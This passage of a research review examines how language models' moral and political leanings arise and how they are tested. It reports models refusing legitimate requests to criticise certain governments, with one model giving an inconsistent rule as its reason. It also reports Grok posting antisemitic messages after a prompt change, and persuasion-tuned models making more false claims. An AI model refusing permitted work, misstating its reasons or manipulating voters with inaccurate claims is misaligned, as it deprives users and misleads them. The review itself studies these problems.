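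*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that may give American answers themselves can still predict what people elsewhere believe. It asked several GPT models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer the MFQ-2. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, reports that the published version compared 103,680 of these estimates with answers from 90,802 people. The models overestimated the moral concern of people in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia. They underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia, and their estimates were least accurate for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Purity was among the values they most consistently underestimated.

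To check whether using English had caused the underestimates for non-Western populations, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages, including Arabic and Urdu, and asked the models in the same languages. The underestimates remained. They also appeared when the researchers used data from 63 countries and a different theory of morality, based on forms of cooperation such as family loyalty and reciprocity.

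The models tested were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with similar tests on Llama and Gemini Pro. Newer models may give better estimates. The human answers may also be unrepresentative, because the main survey ran online and may have reached people who are better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than their neighbours. Weighting the answers by age and sex does not correct for that. If these people hold more Western values than their compatriots, the models' estimates for those countries could be even further from what most people there believe.

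## Where the differences between models come from

When Huang, Lu and Cai gave eight models the same stories in several languages, the judgments varied more between models than between languages. The differences between models could come from the pretraining text, the post-training, the written specification or the system prompt. To show that one of these is responsible, researchers have to change it while keeping the others fixed, then measure again. Much of the published evidence is consistent with such a claim but doesn't establish it. Most of the experiments also use small open-weight models, because outsiders cannot retrain GPT or Claude.

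### The politics of the training text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the training text of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open models chosen because their data do not overlap. They used language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral. Among the rest, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. Political documents were rarer in Olmo 3's post-training data, but the left-leaning majority among them was larger, at 6.3 to one and 4.5 to one in the two post-training stages. The true ratios may be higher, since the classifier missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones when the team tested it on news.

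The team then compared the stances in the text with those in the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. For the text, they subtracted the number of documents opposing a policy from the number supporting it and divided by the total, so 60 documents for and 20 against would give 0.5. For the models, they used 239 statements from European voting advice websites and collected 2,160 answers to each, varying the wording. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.88 on average.

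Ceron and colleagues call this an association, not a cause. The four pretraining collections also correlated with one another at 0.96, so Falcon's opinions would probably match Olmo's training text nearly as well as Falcon's own. The result shows that the models and the web have similar leanings. Pretraining text is therefore a plausible source of what models have in common, but a weaker explanation of why they differ.

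### Moral directions inside the network

Each layer of a language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues looked for the moral foundations in the activations of seven pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Each pair consisted of a base model, which has had only pretraining, and the instruction-tuned version that the developer made from it.

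The team expanded the Moral Foundations Vignettes to about 200 scenes per foundation and recorded the activations at the last token of each scene. To find the direction for loyalty, for example, they averaged the activations for the loyalty scenes and subtracted the average for a set of comparison scenes:

$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A}\mathbf{h}_i - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{j \in B}\mathbf{h}_j$$

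Here $A$ is the set of loyalty scenes, $B$ is the comparison set (in the main tests, odd but harmless behaviour), and $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the list of activations for scene $i$. The result was then scaled to length 1.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but an invented example with two shows the method. If the activations average (4, 3) for the loyalty scenes and (1, −1) for the harmless ones, the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the loyalty direction is (0.6, 0.8). A new text with activations (2, 1) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 for loyalty. To "steer" the model, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding twice the direction changes (2, 1) to (3.2, 2.6) and raises the score to 4.

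The directions also picked out moral content in Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, though not sharply. In the base model with the clearest directions, a post about a given foundation scored higher than a non-moral post in about 66% of random pairs (chance is 50%). For loyalty, the figure was about 56% in the typical base model. These figures use the best-performing layer for each foundation, which biases them upward.

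Yu's team got stronger results from steering, in which they added or subtracted each direction at up to 20% of the usual size of the activations while the model answered the MFQ-2. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the foundation's ratings rose and fell almost linearly with the amount added. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models checked. This is causal evidence that the directions affect the ratings, but it doesn't show how much weight a model gives to loyalty without steering.

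The effect on how models described their politics was weaker than the paper's main text implies. Because the binding foundations are linked to conservatism, pushing a model towards care and away from authority should make it describe itself as more liberal. That happened in only 4 of the 14 models, and several instruction-tuned models did not change their self-descriptions at all. The same push shifted answers to Schwartz's values questionnaire in the predicted direction about three-quarters of the time.

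### What pretraining leaves and post-training changes

All seven base models already had all five directions, so the distinctions between foundations form before any post-training. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) observed this in a small model, Olmo 2, using 37 saved copies from early in its pretraining. At the start, the directions for six foundations were almost unrelated. Within 2,000 to 5,000 training steps, they shared a common component but remained distinct, and this arrangement changed only slowly up to step 36,000.

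Yu and colleagues found that post-training changed the directions differently in each model family. It made care easier to distinguish in the smaller Llama model and sanctity easier to distinguish in Mistral, but made all five foundations harder to distinguish in the smallest Qwen model. It also made Llama and Mistral more responsive to steering and the Qwen models less responsive. Because each pair shares the same base, these differences must come from post-training, but the comparison doesn't show which part of post-training caused them.

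*Whose Norms?* (2026) also compared models' behaviour before and after instruction tuning, using situations where a cultural norm conflicts with what a person prefers. Instruction tuning moved Llama clearly towards allowing the preference and Qwen slightly in the same direction, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards following the norm. These differences between developers' post-training could help explain why models cluster by company.

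### Do models separate individualizing from binding foundations?

Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence that three small base models group the moral foundations as Moral Foundations Theory does, with the individualizing foundations close together inside the network and the binding ones close together as well. In one of the models, care and sanctity, which the theory puts in different groups, fell into the same cluster at 10 of the 16 layers.

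However, the statistical test could not have confirmed the split. Six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even if the predicted division had fitted best, the p-value would have been 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05. In fact, the predicted division never ranked higher than fourth of the ten.

Yu's team also did not find the two groups, using larger models and a different method. Sanctity stood apart from the other foundations in 12 of the 14 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care, also in 12 of 14, and loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all of them. Yu's team suggests that training rewards compliance, which draws fairness, loyalty and authority together. This is a guess, and it has to account for the same pattern in most of the base models, which have not been trained as assistants.

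The two studies have different results for sanctity, perhaps because one used Reddit posts and the other used short sentences written by Claude. Both found that the two-group scheme fits these networks poorly, as it did the vignette ratings that Kirgis collected. Neither result is evidence for or against the theory as an account of people.

Yu and colleagues think that separate directions support Haidt over Gray, who holds that all moral judgment is about harm, but the evidence is less clear. Reblitz-Richardson found that the directions share a component that six non-moral concepts, such as tense and number, lack. Gray could interpret this component as perceived harm, but it could also be emotional charge, which Reblitz-Richardson did not rule out.

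### How fine-tuning sets a model's opinions

Post-training usually consists mainly of supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran both stages themselves on small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. At intervals during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

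The choice of training examples made a large difference. The WildChat dataset consists of real conversations with OpenAI's older chatbots, and 72% of its relevant answers were neutral. A language model wrote the Alpaca dataset, where 67% of the relevant answers were supportive. Neither dataset was meant to teach a view on immigration. After training on WildChat, the smaller Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed, while that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. The base model and the questions were the same, so the examples caused the difference.

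Preference training on two popular datasets changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect as minimal to none, but in their own figures one method, SimPO, raised support on climate change by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised support on immigration. The team found that the better and worse answers in these datasets usually take the same position and differ in style or length, which likely explains why most changes were small.

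To test this, they wrote 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. Rewarding the supportive answers with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method, raised support on immigration by 0.53. Rewarding the opposed answers moved the model only part of the way, because fine-tuning had left it unlikely to give them. An older method, PPO, barely moved the model in either direction because it penalises departures from the fine-tuned model. So preference training can change a model's views if the answers in each pair express different views, but the result depends on the method and the model's starting point.

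A test on much larger models suggests the same thing. In Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, researchers applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models behaved much like the released ones on safety tests, including a set of alignment dilemmas. The tests covered behaviors such as cheating and unnecessary refusals but not loyalty or fairness, and the researchers do not extend the finding to other companies' models.

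Knowing which training stage produced a difference does not identify the examples responsible. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing the fine-tuning examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. If Google cannot reliably trace a trait to particular examples in its own data, outsiders are unlikely to be able to do so from a model's answers.

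### Does preference training narrow the range of views?

Critics often say that training on human preferences narrows models' range of opinions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that such training moved models towards the views of liberal, richer and more educated people, and away from those of older and religious people. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites later work in which Llama, Gemma and GPT-3 models gave answers with about 50% less entropy after post-training, meaning the answers were concentrated on fewer options. The answers were also further from the spread of human opinion. Because this work compared models before and after all of post-training, it doesn't show how much of the change came from the preference stage.

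Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, separated the effects of the post-training stages using Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage. They collected 16 answers to every prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Olmo's Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, had learned from the output of just two other models, while the Instruct version, which answers directly, had learned from a wider mix.

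| Change in variety, as % of the base model's | Think | Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training (DPO) | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left at the end | 38 | 34 |

Think and Instruct both lost about two-thirds of their variety. Preference training accounts for little of the loss in Think and about a third of it in Instruct, and imitating example answers accounts for more in both. Versions that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety. Post-training as a whole does reduce variety, as critics usually say, but they put too much of the blame on preference training. The comparison is imperfect because the developers trained Instruct from a copy of Think and changed several things about the data at once.

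Less varied answers also do not necessarily express fewer opinions. On a set of value-laden questions, Think's answers lost 78% of their variety but still contradicted one another more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected several positions or incoherence. The measure of variety would also give a low score to a model that always answered with the same careful summary of both sides. Such a model fails at distributional pluralism because its answers do not match the spread of public opinion, but it may do well at Overton pluralism.

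For many groups, post-training seems to change which views a model offers by default more than which views it can reproduce. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) had a base Llama model guess how people in various countries would answer survey questions, choosing the set of guesses that fitted together best. Given these guesses as examples, the chat version predicted the most common answer in each country 71.7% of the time, about as well as with real survey answers (71.2%) and much better than with no examples. The examples did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria or Russia, and they made predictions for Brazil worse.

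### What developers write down

A developer can also state the values it wants a model to have and build its training data around them. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be fair to people across the political spectrum. By default, Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and generally keep its opinions on hot-button issues to itself, as most professionals dealing with the public do. Businesses can change some of these defaults, for instance to have Claude argue one side for debating practice. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks for an objective point of view. The assistant should describe the significant positions fairly, especially those with good evidence, and should not steer users towards an agenda. xAI has published system prompts for Grok. In versions from 2025, it told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased,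 and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that are well substantiated.

The Anthropic and OpenAI documents call for much the same restraint on contested politics, so their wording can explain little of any difference between Claude and GPT on those questions. xAI's instructions put more emphasis on suspicion of established sources and less on avoiding offence. On honesty, Claude's behaviour seems to match Anthropic's constitution, which rules out even white lies. Claude models stood out on Philosophy Bench for refusing tasks that required deception. This is consistent with the constitution having shaped the models, but Anthropic could have trained for honesty without writing it down.

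There is experimental evidence that stated values do not stay separate in training. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained copies of four small and medium-sized open models on one value at a time. They then tested each copy on scenarios involving the other values. If $a$ is how strongly the model's actions favoured a second value before training, from 0 to 1, and $a'$ is the figure afterwards, the spillover is

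$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \geq a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 gives 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so training closed half of the remaining gap. A fall from 0.4 to 0.3 gives −0.25.

Liu's team tried to predict these spillovers before training. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted them, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the network's activations when it applied the two values was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.45. Someone who compares two companies' specifications line by line may therefore misjudge how the resulting models will differ, even if both companies train faithfully on what they wrote. The conflicts between rules that Zhang's team found in OpenAI's specification make the differences even harder to predict.

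### A changed prompt

In July 2025, Grok's account on the social network X began posting antisemitic messages and praising Hitler. Two days earlier, xAI had added the line about politically incorrect claims to its published prompt. xAI removed the line after the posts began, and many observers thought it had caused them.

xAI's own explanation, a few days later, was different. It blamed a separate update that had been active for 16 hours and had brought back old instructions, among them to tell it like it is without fear of offending the politically correct, and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. xAI said that it had found the responsible lines by experimenting with the instructions, and that the underlying model was not involved. If this account is accurate, it is causal evidence from a deployed product that a few sentences can override the restraint a model normally shows.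 It also means that people who relied on the published prompt were looking at the wrong text.

### What an outside tester can attribute

How much a tester can learn about causes depends on what the developer releases.

| What the tester has | What the tester can isolate | What remains mixed together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A consumer app | The effect of the user's wording | Everything the company did, including hidden instructions |
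| A programming interface | The effect of the tester's own system prompt | Pretraining, post-training and any instructions the company adds |
| Base and post-trained versions | The effect of post-training as a whole | Its stages, methods and examples |
| Training data and a copy from each stage | The change at each stage and, with retraining, the effect of particular data | The effect of single examples |

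Most of the models people use every day are in the first two rows. Kirgis tested the models through programming interfaces, so the prompts in consumer apps probably did not produce the clusters he found. But differences between companies in pretraining text, fine-tuning examples or written specifications would each make one company's models resemble one another. The experiments on small models make fine-tuning the most likely main source, but nobody has published such an experiment on the moral foundations of a leading commercial model.

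Even with full access, a tester might not be able to attribute, say, 30% of a model's low loyalty score to pretraining and 70% to fine-tuning. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, how far the same preference method moved a model depended on the position fine-tuning had left it in. When the effect of one stage depends on another, there is no single correct way to divide the result between them. A tester can still ask what would change if the developer replaced one stage and kept the rest, which is the more useful question for someone who wants a different model.

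## Political questions and the influence of chatbots on voters

People's scores on the moral foundations partly predict their politics, so a model that judges cruelty severely and disloyalty leniently might lean left. This would matter in an election only if the lean showed up in the model's answers to voters and those answers influenced some of them. Researchers have mostly studied these steps separately.

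### From moral weights to political answers

On average, the models that Kirgis tested had a moral profile resembling that of American liberals. Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025) set out to check such resemblances against human data in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*. They had models answer first with no assigned role, then as holders of a given ideology, and then as people with particular demographic traits. Only the answers without a role bear on a model's default politics, and even a match between those answers and a human group's is weak evidence, as with GPT-3's apparent conservatism.

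In *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how changing a model's moral weights affects its political positions. They gave 12 models, including GPT-5.2, a moral profile that either agreed or disagreed with every questionnaire item about one foundation. Each model then took the Political Compass Test, whose 62 propositions place a respondent on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian), both scored from −10 to 10. The table shows the average score with a profile endorsing a foundation minus the average with a profile rejecting it.

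| Foundation | Economic axis (+ is right) | Social axis (+ is authoritarian) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Care | −5.76 | −3.67 |
| Fairness | −6.52 | −3.89 |
| Loyalty | +1.81 | +5.36 |
| Authority | +2.90 | +6.80 |
| Purity | +0.61 | +4.83 |

This is the pattern that Haidt and Graham described in people, but the models may have been reproducing what they had read about people. When Yuan's team asked them to predict how someone else with the same profile would answer, the social shift for loyalty grew from 5.36 to 6.64. It grew to 8.34 when the models acted as a political strategist trying to win over such a voter. If a model were deriving its politics from its own values, it should not shift further when the values belong to somebody else. The figures also compare complete endorsement with complete rejection, and no deployed model's profile is close to either.

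Yu's team changed the models' internal activations instead of their instructions and found a less reliable effect on politics. Low loyalty scores may therefore contribute to left-leaning answers, but nobody can infer a model's politics from its moral profile with much confidence, so it is better to test the political answers directly.

### Six models before the Swedish election

In the weeks before the Swedish parliamentary election of September 2026, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues had six models carry out 77 writing tasks, such as speeches, press releases and LinkedIn posts, on each of 107 proposals (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). They chose writing tasks because they thought voters seldom ask a chatbot for its ideology and more often ask it to write something. Most of the proposals came from Swedish online voting guides, which match a user's answers with the parties'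 positions. Each request came in three versions, one that only stated the proposal, one that called it a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. That made 148,302 requests, all in Swedish.

Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the texts on a five-point scale from "only pro" (+2) to "only con" (−2), with refusals counted separately. A model's position on a proposal is its average grade across the tasks. For example, when asked to write about introducing a third legal gender, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts only in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 only against, and refused three times. Its position is therefore (22 + 1 − 17 − 40)/74 = −0.46. The other five models averaged +0.83.

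The team then measured each model's distance from each party over the 97 proposals on which all eight parliamentary parties had a recorded position:

$$D_{mp} = \frac{1}{97}\sum_{i=1}^{97} \left| b_{mi} - p_{pi} \right|$$

Here $b_{mi}$ is the position of model $m$ on proposal $i$, and $p_{pi}$ is the position of party $p$, which can be −2, −1, +1 or +2. The Social Democrats, the largest party, were closest to all six models, at distances from 1.45 to 1.52. The gaps between parties were small, though, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. For Grok, the Social Democrats and the centre-right Moderates were practically tied. Chalmers University of Technology announced the result in *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

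The headline goes further than the method allows, for two reasons. The first is that the distance measure makes a neutral model look closest to the party with the mildest answers. Suppose a model writes neutral text about everything, so that all its positions are 0. Its distance is exactly 2 from a party that always answers ±2 and exactly 1 from a party that always answers ±1, whatever the two parties believe. Its distance from a party that gives strong and mild answers equally often would be about 1.5, so a model could be "near the Social Democrats" without agreeing with them about anything.

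The other reason is that the supposedly neutral requests seem to have led the models to agree with the proposals. Bruinsma and colleagues give the example of a request for an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which most writers would read as a request for a supportive essay. No model wrote mostly opposing texts on any of the 107 proposals. The five models other than Grok leaned towards introducing a third legal gender (+0.83) and towards repealing the law that governs changes of legal gender (+0.79), although Swedish progressives want the first and conservatives the second. They also leaned towards imprisoning children (+0.63). If a model argues for whatever proposal it is given, its support for left-wing and right-wing proposals cancels out and it ends up in the middle.

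Neither problem affects the comparison between models nearly as much, because all six got the same requests. Grok was on average more supportive than the others of deporting dual citizens (+1.55 vs. +0.68), banning burqas in public (+1.36 vs. +0.54) and making teachers and health workers report undocumented migrants (+1.22 vs. −0.03). Obedience to the requests could explain some of this, since Grok wrote one-sidedly supportive text more often than any other model. But it can't explain why Grok argued against a third legal gender when the others argued for it. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects the difference to Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views.

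### The same models in an American newspaper's test

In June 2026, *The Washington Post* put political questions to six models and got very different results. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as built on Christian and conservative principles, gave left-leaning answers half the time.

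| Developer | Sweden: proposals on which at least half the texts were neutral (of 107) | *Washington Post*: answers with only left-leaning arguments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 77 | 80% |
| Google | 43 | 7% |
| Anthropic | 31 | 43% |
| DeepSeek | 11 | 70% |
| xAI | 9 | 40% |

OpenAI's model wrote the most balanced texts in the Swedish test but gave the most one-sided answers in the American one. A change of model may be part of the explanation, since only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 took part in both tests in the same version. The difference in tasks probably matters more. A model that gives a verdict when asked whether the death penalty is right can still write a neutral report or press release, because those tasks call for description.

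The two tests also counted different things. The Swedish test labelled each text as for or against a proposal, and only then compared the texts with the parties. The *Post* sorted arguments into left and right from the start, by American standards. A model with the same outlook can be left of centre in one country and near the middle in another. For example, GPT-5.5's support for a single-payer health system counts as left-wing in the United States, but tax-funded health care is hardly a partisan position in Sweden. Bruinsma and colleagues make a similar point about earlier research with the same kind of writing tasks, in which every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

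The *Post*'s test was also small. All the percentages that The Decoder reports would fit a set of 30 questions. If there were 30, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 differ by a single answer, and only large gaps, such as the one between GPT-5.5 and Gemini, are informative. On trans rights, however, Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position, and it also stood out on gender in the Swedish test. Because two such different tests agree, it is more likely that xAI has shaped the model on that topic, as The Decoder suspects.

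Nor is a one-sided answer always a fault. One of the questions was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory, and Gemini was the only model that offered an argument in favour. A simple count treats a refusal to argue for conquest like a refusal to argue for lower taxes. The Decoder adds that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with the scientific consensus. On the death penalty, by contrast, the side that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek left out is one that most Americans have held for decades, and there the omission is harder to defend. (Philosophers and computer scientists dispute whether full neutrality is possible at all.)

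Researchers who use a language model to grade political slant should also check its accuracy. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, had models classify news articles and found that they often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. The models recognised 19.2% of far-left content and only 2.0% of far-right content. A grader that made the same errors would report a left-wing slant in balanced text. Two people were due to check a sample of 540 of Gemini's labels for the Swedish data, but they had not finished when the results came out.

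### Which leaders a model will help to criticise

A model can also affect politics by declining to write something. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, studied requests to criticise governments in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). It put seven requests to ten models in March 2026. Two of the requests asked for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The targets were leaders and institutions in five places that punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

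Overall, the models refused 14% of requests for critical material about the permissive group and 34% of those about the restrictive group, though individual models differed a great deal.

| Model | Refusals, permissive group | Refusals, restrictive group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
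| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Board sent all the requests in English from an Australian address, to models running mostly in the United States, so no Thai or Saudi law applied to the person asking. Gemini 3 Pro nevertheless cited Thailand's law against insulting the king. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to write a flyer against Xi Jinping, saying it would not do this for any political leader, but it wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles in all five attempts. Such explanations are weak evidence of why a model refused, as the Board warns, and they would mislead a user who took them for company policy.

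It is unclear whether the models are responding to speech laws. Sonnet refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan, which protects free speech, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Sensitivity about China would explain this better than Taiwan's laws. Concern for protesters' safety might also account for some refusals, since the models refused flyers more often than poems. With only ten jurisdictions, the data can't separate these explanations.

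Three other requests asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and the models refused these equally often (41%) for both groups. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. They were also less likely to say there were good reasons to join a protest against the restrictive ones, usually because of the danger to the protester. Llama 4 Maverick refused every request for a flyer against Xi, but whenever it gave an opinion on supporting one of the restrictive governments or its leaders, it answered no. With an opinion survey alone, researchers would have classed it as a critic of these governments and missed its reluctance to help others criticise them.

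### How developers test for even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of their own models in the autumn of 2025. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes Anthropic's test, which uses pairs of prompts that make the same request from opposite sides, such as an essay on why the Democrats have the better health policy and the same essay about the Republicans. A grading model judges whether the two replies are equally willing, detailed and well supported. A pair would fail if one reply gave three paragraphs of evidence for its party and the other gave a hedged list, even if each reply looked acceptable on its own.

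Comparing replies in pairs avoids having to decide what a neutral essay on health policy looks like. Anything that affects both replies equally, such as a grader's bias toward long answers, also cancels out. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. The grader rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%.

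A high score means that a model helps both sides when they ask. It doesn't measure what the model volunteers when the user has taken no side, which is what the *Post* tested. GPT-5.5 could write excellent essays for both parties on request and still argue only against the death penalty when someone simply asks about it. In the Swedish study, Grok's default texts were quite unlike the other models', yet all the models, including Grok, followed an instruction to support a proposal in 83% to 93% of cases and an instruction to oppose one in 97% to 99%. A model that refuses both requests in a pair is also even-handed, so Anthropic reports refusals separately.

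OpenAI, in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), used about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, running from emotionally charged left-wing wording through neutral wording to charged right-wing wording. A model graded the replies for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- inflaming it
- stating a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side
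- refusing without good reason

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less political bias than their predecessors. The remaining bias appeared mostly in replies to charged prompts, and left-wing ones influenced the replies more than right-wing ones did.

The company also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies show signs of political bias. This is far below the *Post*'s 80% partly because it is a share of all replies, most of which concern recipes, code or homework. If one reply in a hundred were political (an invented figure), 0.01% of all replies would be 1% of the political ones. The rest of the gap has to come from the definition of bias, the choice of questions or the change from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The rate among political replies would be more useful to voters.

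### Do users notice?

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked members of the public, rather than a grading model, to judge the slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans compared pairs of anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, in 180,126 evaluations. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. The *Post* found the same two extremes a year later, using another method and newer models. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, people perceived nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning.

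The researchers think it unlikely that people mistook inconvenient facts for bias, because their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts cannot settle, and because Democrats saw the slant too. The second reason is stronger, as Democrats had no obvious reason to complain. Perceptions can still be outdated or wrong. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reported that in a later update, covering models up to the late summer of 2025, people rated Grok as the most left-wing model. Either xAI changed Grok substantially before the 2026 tests, or people were reacting to topics other than migration and gender.

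When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people perceived less slant, and Republicans in particular were somewhat more interested in using them. OpenAI objected to the study. The researchers replied, in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, that they were measuring what users perceive, not what companies intend.

These people were looking for slant by comparing two answers side by side, but people can miss it when they see only one answer and are concentrating on their writing. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which reports two experiments with 2,582 participants. People wrote about a public issue while an assistant offered to complete their sentences, always in favour of one side. Afterwards, their own attitudes had moved towards that side. Most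 had not noticed that the suggestions were biased, and warning them about it, before or after, did not reduce the effect.

### Models told to persuade

The largest experiments on influence used models explicitly told to change people's minds. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Model size and tailoring arguments to the individual made fairly little difference. Additional training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and the choice of instructions by up to 27%. Filling the conversation with factual claims was the most effective approach. A model optimised in every respect moved people by about 16 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. However, the methods that made models more persuasive also made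 their claims less accurate.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested persuasion about candidates in real campaigns. Before the 2024 American election, 2,306 people talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier research had found for television advertisements. The model arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters by about 1.5 points. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025, voters on the opposing side moved by about 10 points. Here too, the models persuaded people mainly through facts and evidence. The models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims in all three countries.

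Most people who move a few points on such a scale still vote as they had planned, so a shift of 3.9 points does not mean that 3.9% of voters changed sides. Participants also agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot for a study, which few committed voters would do for an opposing campaign. Outside an experiment, a campaign's main difficulty would be getting voters to have that conversation.

### Models with a slant and no orders to persuade

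People who use an ordinary chatbot are already paying attention, because they came to it with a question, but nobody has told the chatbot to persuade them. Fisher and colleagues (2025) came closer to this case in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a chatbot that either had hidden instructions to answer as a partisan of the left or right, or had no such instructions. Some participants formed opinions on little-known policies, and all of them divided a city's budget as if they were its mayor. Those with a partisan chatbot moved towards its side, even when it was the opposite of their own. But the partisan chatbot was playing a radical, and its answers were much more slanted than GPT-5.5's list of arguments against the death penalty. The autocomplete experiments have a similar limitation, because the researchers built in the bias.

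A default slant probably has some effect, but a smaller one per conversation than deliberate persuasion had in the experiments. In both large studies, people were persuaded by facts and evidence, which an answer that lists only one side's arguments also provides. But such an answer doesn't pursue the user's objections for several rounds, and the user may ask for the other side. Slant could also drive people away instead of converting them, if Republicans who find a chatbot biased stop using it for politics. A user's history with a chatbot might strengthen or weaken these effects. The Swedish study tested isolated requests, and Bastiaan Bruinsma names conversation history and the effect on votes as the next things to investigate.

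### Asking a chatbot whom to vote for

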